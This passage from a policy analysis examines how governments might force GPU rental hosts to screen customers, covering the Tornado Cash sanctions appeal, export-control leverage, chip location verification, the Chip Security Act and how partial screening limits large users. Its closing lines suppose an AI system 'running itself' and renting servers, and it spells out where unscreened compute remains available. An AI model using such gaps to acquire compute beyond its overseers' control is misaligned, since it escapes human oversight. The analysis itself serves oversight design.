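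They won on appeal in November 2024. Judge Willett (2024) explained for a three-judge panel in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and that property must be something a person can own. Tornado Cash's developers could at first change the pool programs, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 programs permanently unchangeable. Since then nobody has been able to remove those programs or keep anyone from using them, so nobody can own them.

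The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts or services, which its regulations count as property. The judges disagreed, because a contract needs a second party and the programs had no operator to be one. Nor was the code a service, since a service involves human effort and the code was only a tool. The judges also noted that the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean users from withdrawing their money.

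The ruling covered only programs that no one could change. Tornado Cash had others that people could still change, including a registry of "relayers", outsiders who pay a user's transaction fee to keep the withdrawal anonymous. Willett wrote that the developers could disconnect changeable programs if they chose to comply with sanctions. The panel also did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could sanction.

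According to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, the Treasury asked the trial court in March 2025 to limit the judgment to the unchangeable programs, because the appeals court had not settled the other questions. Three days later it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the court. In April the trial judge still barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions, because it had kept the option of restoring them.

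None of this protected the founders. Blockhead's *Treasury Department Lifts Sanctions on Tornado Cash, Reaffirms Commitment to Cybersecurity* (2025) reported that Roman Semenov stayed on the sanctions list after the code was removed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. The law firm Willkie (2025) lists that verdict beside the appeals ruling. The two are compatible because the ruling concerned what the government may block, while the verdict concerned what Storm had done.

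The law is more settled when someone openly runs the service. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in September 2026 a second appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated a different mixing service.

### Why GPU networks have less room to hide

The argument that won the Tornado Cash appeal applies poorly to GPU rentals. The trial court had compared the pool programs to a vending machine, and Willett rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. Code on a blockchain might match a renter with a host and hold the deposit without anyone in charge, but the model has to run on a particular machine, which the host can turn off just as an owner can unplug a vending machine.

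A matching program that survived a ban also couldn't supply any computing power unless hosts kept offering their servers and accepting its orders. Tornado Cash, by contrast, kept working under sanctions because it only had to move entries on a blockchain that thousands of computers maintain.

Many networks wouldn't qualify for the exception anyway. *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, by the law firm BCLP, points out that the organisations behind decentralized networks often keep some control over them, so the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* says developers face an awkward choice because some legislation requires decentralized organisations to keep their code upgradable, but the power to upgrade it may bring it back within the Treasury's reach. A GPU network also has practical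 reasons to keep that power, since it has to support new chips and fix security flaws.

The ruling also interpreted only one sanctions law, from 1977. A screening law could apply to people who supply access to large servers, even if no one owns the matching code. Such a law might still face a constitutional challenge if it punished people only for publishing software. The Tornado Cash plaintiffs lost their free-speech and due-process claims in the trial court and didn't appeal them, so the appeals court never considered them.

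The main difficulty is practical, because if a network's company dissolved and its developers gave up control, the duty would fall on hosts, who are numerous, often abroad and poorly placed to check documents.

### What holds a government has over foreign hosts

US export law still applies to an advanced chip after it leaves the country, so a sale or transfer between foreigners can need a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) backs its November 2026 rule with threats against people and governments. It may put foreigners who help others evade the rule on its list of restricted companies or temporarily cut off their access to US exports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export system. The threats cover evasion of any part of the rule, including the requirement for a licence to send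 any quantity of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. But the rule restricts remote access only when it involves very large amounts of computing power, so BIS would have to extend those restrictions before it could use these threats over the rental of a single server.

Legal authority over chips also doesn't guarantee control of them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That figure is uncertain because researchers have to infer it from the schemes that came to light. That many chips would fill about 56,000 eight-GPU servers, 25 times the high estimate for the scattered rental market. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

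Private companies can sometimes act faster than officials. If a host doesn't screen its customers, hardware sellers can refuse its next order, warranty repairs or technical support. A host that plans to expand has to take that threat seriously.

The data centre that houses a server has more immediate control over it. An eight-GPU H100 server running constantly for 30 days uses about 7,200 kilowatt-hours, as much as eight average American homes. Few people can power and cool such a machine at home, so most owners rent space at a colocation site, a data centre that houses other people's equipment. A government could make these sites require screening in their contracts and disconnect hosts that don't comply.

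Hosts also want to spend what they earn. Card companies can stop serving a marketplace, and cryptocurrency exchanges can refuse to convert a host's tokens into ordinary money. The companies that issue the main dollar-linked coins can freeze coins in a particular wallet. A host could still sell tokens privately or spend them directly, at some extra cost and risk.

Most of these holds weaken as the hardware ages.

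| Hold | On a new server | On old or second-hand cards |
|---|---|---|
| US jurisdiction over the chip | Officials can set conditions before it ships and trace the first buyer | The law may still apply to a resale, but officials may not know who owns the card |
| Seller and support | The host needs repairs, support and perhaps more chips | The warranty has ended, and the software already works |
| Colocation site | Power and cooling tie the server to a data centre | Still strong for whole servers; weak for gaming cards, which can run at home |
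| Payments and exchanges | The host needs income to pay for an expensive machine | The host has lower costs and can wait longer for payment |
| Pressure on the host's country | The government can ask importers for records | Local sales may leave no useful record |

Older servers matter because memory hasn't improved as much as speed. Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020, and the United States did not restrict its export to China until 2022. A server with eight 80 GB A100s has as much memory as an H100 server, just enough to hold a 1-trillion-parameter model, though the model would run slowly. Sellers and licensing officers have little leverage over an owner who bought the machine before the restrictions, so the data centre and the payment companies are better places to apply pressure.

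### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could help a government find servers abroad. In the most promising version, a trusted computer sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

A chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it. Because real networks add delays, the method can rule out a distant country more easily than a neighbouring one.

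An early study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, found that such checks could run on software alone at fairly low cost, and suggested combining them with a central registry of chips. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the checks on H100s, so the method doesn't depend on future hardware.

Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five kinds of location check. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and timed messages met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages in any of them. Feldgoise said timed messages still had serious limits and saw inspections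 as a useful follow-up.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether it could track its chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in Congress's Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could do it. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

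The Chip Security Act had not become law by mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include it. As of October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, the act was still one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's text.

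*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's wording, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A server that is already abroad and stays with its owner would apparently escape the requirement. If the owner sold it, the duty could apply, but only if officials learned of the sale. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the act allows "periodic" inspections, because an owner who can predict a visit can move machines in or out beforehand.

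A location check would not reveal who is renting the machine. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving a US company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. The registry would be more useful for customer screening than the location. If a supervisor knew that a building held 50 suitable servers and the marketplaces' records covered only 30, it could ask the owner about the other 20.

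### How a supervisor would know whether the duty works

A supervisor could start with test purchases, in which authorised testers try to rent a whole server without giving a name, or with false documents that the government issued for the purpose. A company fails if a tester gets the machine, but refusals don't prove that it complies. If a company refused all 20 testers, it could still be accepting up to 14 percent of such customers, at the 95 percent confidence level. If it refused all of 100 testers, that figure would fall to 3 percent. The supervisor would also have to vary the testers' accounts and payment methods, because companies may learn to recognise them. To run tests abroad, it would need the host country's permission or help.

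Audits can find problems that testers miss. An auditor would sample rentals above the limit from the billing records and check that each one has a customer file. A missing file is a failure, and so is one identity document that appears under several names. A jump in rentals just below the limit would be another warning sign. Under a 640 GB limit, that would mean more customers renting seven H100s or four H200s at a time. Some of these customers would be honest people avoiding paperwork, so the auditor should check whether the same person holds several such rentals in one building.

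Employees could fill some of the gaps by reporting violations, particularly at companies that keep two sets of records. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to reward people who report chip export violations. A screening law could offer similar rewards to staff at marketplaces and data centres.

Perfect compliance by known companies would be weak evidence that the duty works if most servers were elsewhere. The supervisor therefore needs to estimate the share of usable servers that renters can get only after a check. It should estimate this share for servers currently available to rent as well as for all servers, since those offered without a check may be easier to get. Growth in the number of servers offered without a check is the sign of failure, even if the share that requires one rises. If companies that check renters bought 1,000 servers while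 companies that don't bought 100, the share might rise, but a thief would have 100 more servers to choose from.

Prices are a cheaper and faster signal. Suppose an H200 server costs $32 an hour with a check and $40 without one, and the two are equally reliable. The $8 difference suggests that some renters will pay to stay anonymous and that unscreened servers are scarce. If the prices are the same, either few people want to avoid the check or companies aren't really carrying it out. Test purchases could show which.

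A large price gap also gives hosts a reason to skip screening. An extra $8 an hour is about $70,000 a year for a server that is always busy. If a host had a 10 percent chance of being caught in any year, the penalty would have to exceed $700,000 to make cheating unprofitable. A small host might not be able to pay that, so losing access to the data centre or the marketplace may deter it more than a fine. If the price gap widens and the number of unscreened servers grows with it, hosts are skipping screening for the extra money.

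### What happens to the servers left outside

Partial screening can hinder large users much more than small ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 5,000 usable servers and a new duty brings screening to 80 percent of them, leaving 1,000 unscreened. A criminal group seeking ten servers would need only 1 percent of those, while a state programme that needs 3,000 would be 2,000 short.

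To keep a user from getting enough servers, the duty has to leave fewer unscreened servers than the user needs:

share that must be screened > 1 − (servers needed ÷ total servers)

Screening would have to cover 40 percent of servers to stop a user who needs 3,000 of them, and 99.8 percent to stop a user who needs ten, which would leave no more than nine servers in the world unscreened. A duty with ordinary gaps can therefore limit how large an operation becomes, but it can't reliably stop someone from running a first copy.

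Limiting how many servers a user can run mostly slows the user down. Ten servers running for 300 days provide as much computing time as 3,000 running for one day. The delay matters a great deal if the user wants to attack many systems at once before their owners can patch them, but it matters less if the user is running a long fraud campaign.

The example assumes that the 1,000 unscreened servers stay where they are, but hosts and customers would react to the duty. The table shows the results when that assumption changes.

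| After the duty begins | Unscreened servers | User who needs 10 | User who needs 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1,000 | Needs 1% of them | 2,000 short |
| Nine in ten unscreened servers become screened or close | 100 | Needs 10% of them | 2,900 short |
| A quarter of the screened servers leave screening | 2,000 | Needs 0.5% of them | 1,000 short |
| Half of the screened servers leave screening | 3,000 | Needs 0.3% of them | Needs every one |

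The supply of unscreened servers could shrink if honest customers came to prefer companies that screen customers, or if data centres and card companies stopped serving those that don't. It could grow if customers would pay a high price for anonymity. Suppose four-fifths of all the servers are busy, leaving 200 of the 1,000 unscreened ones free. If customers using a tenth of the 3,200 busy screened servers refused to show identification, they would need 320 unscreened servers, and the shortage would raise the price. In the short run that would make even ten servers harder to get, but the higher price would also lead more hosts to stop screening.

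With four-fifths of the 5,000 servers in use, only 1,000 were free, so the user who needed 3,000 could not have rented them all at once even without the duty. The duty would mainly stop that user from collecting servers as other rentals ended. The same is true of any operation that needs thousands of servers in the real market, which is scattered and even smaller.

An AI system running itself would reach the limit only as it grew, and its demand would raise the price that tempts other hosts to stop screening. The supervisor would have to respond to a widening price gap within weeks, before many hosts had stopped screening.
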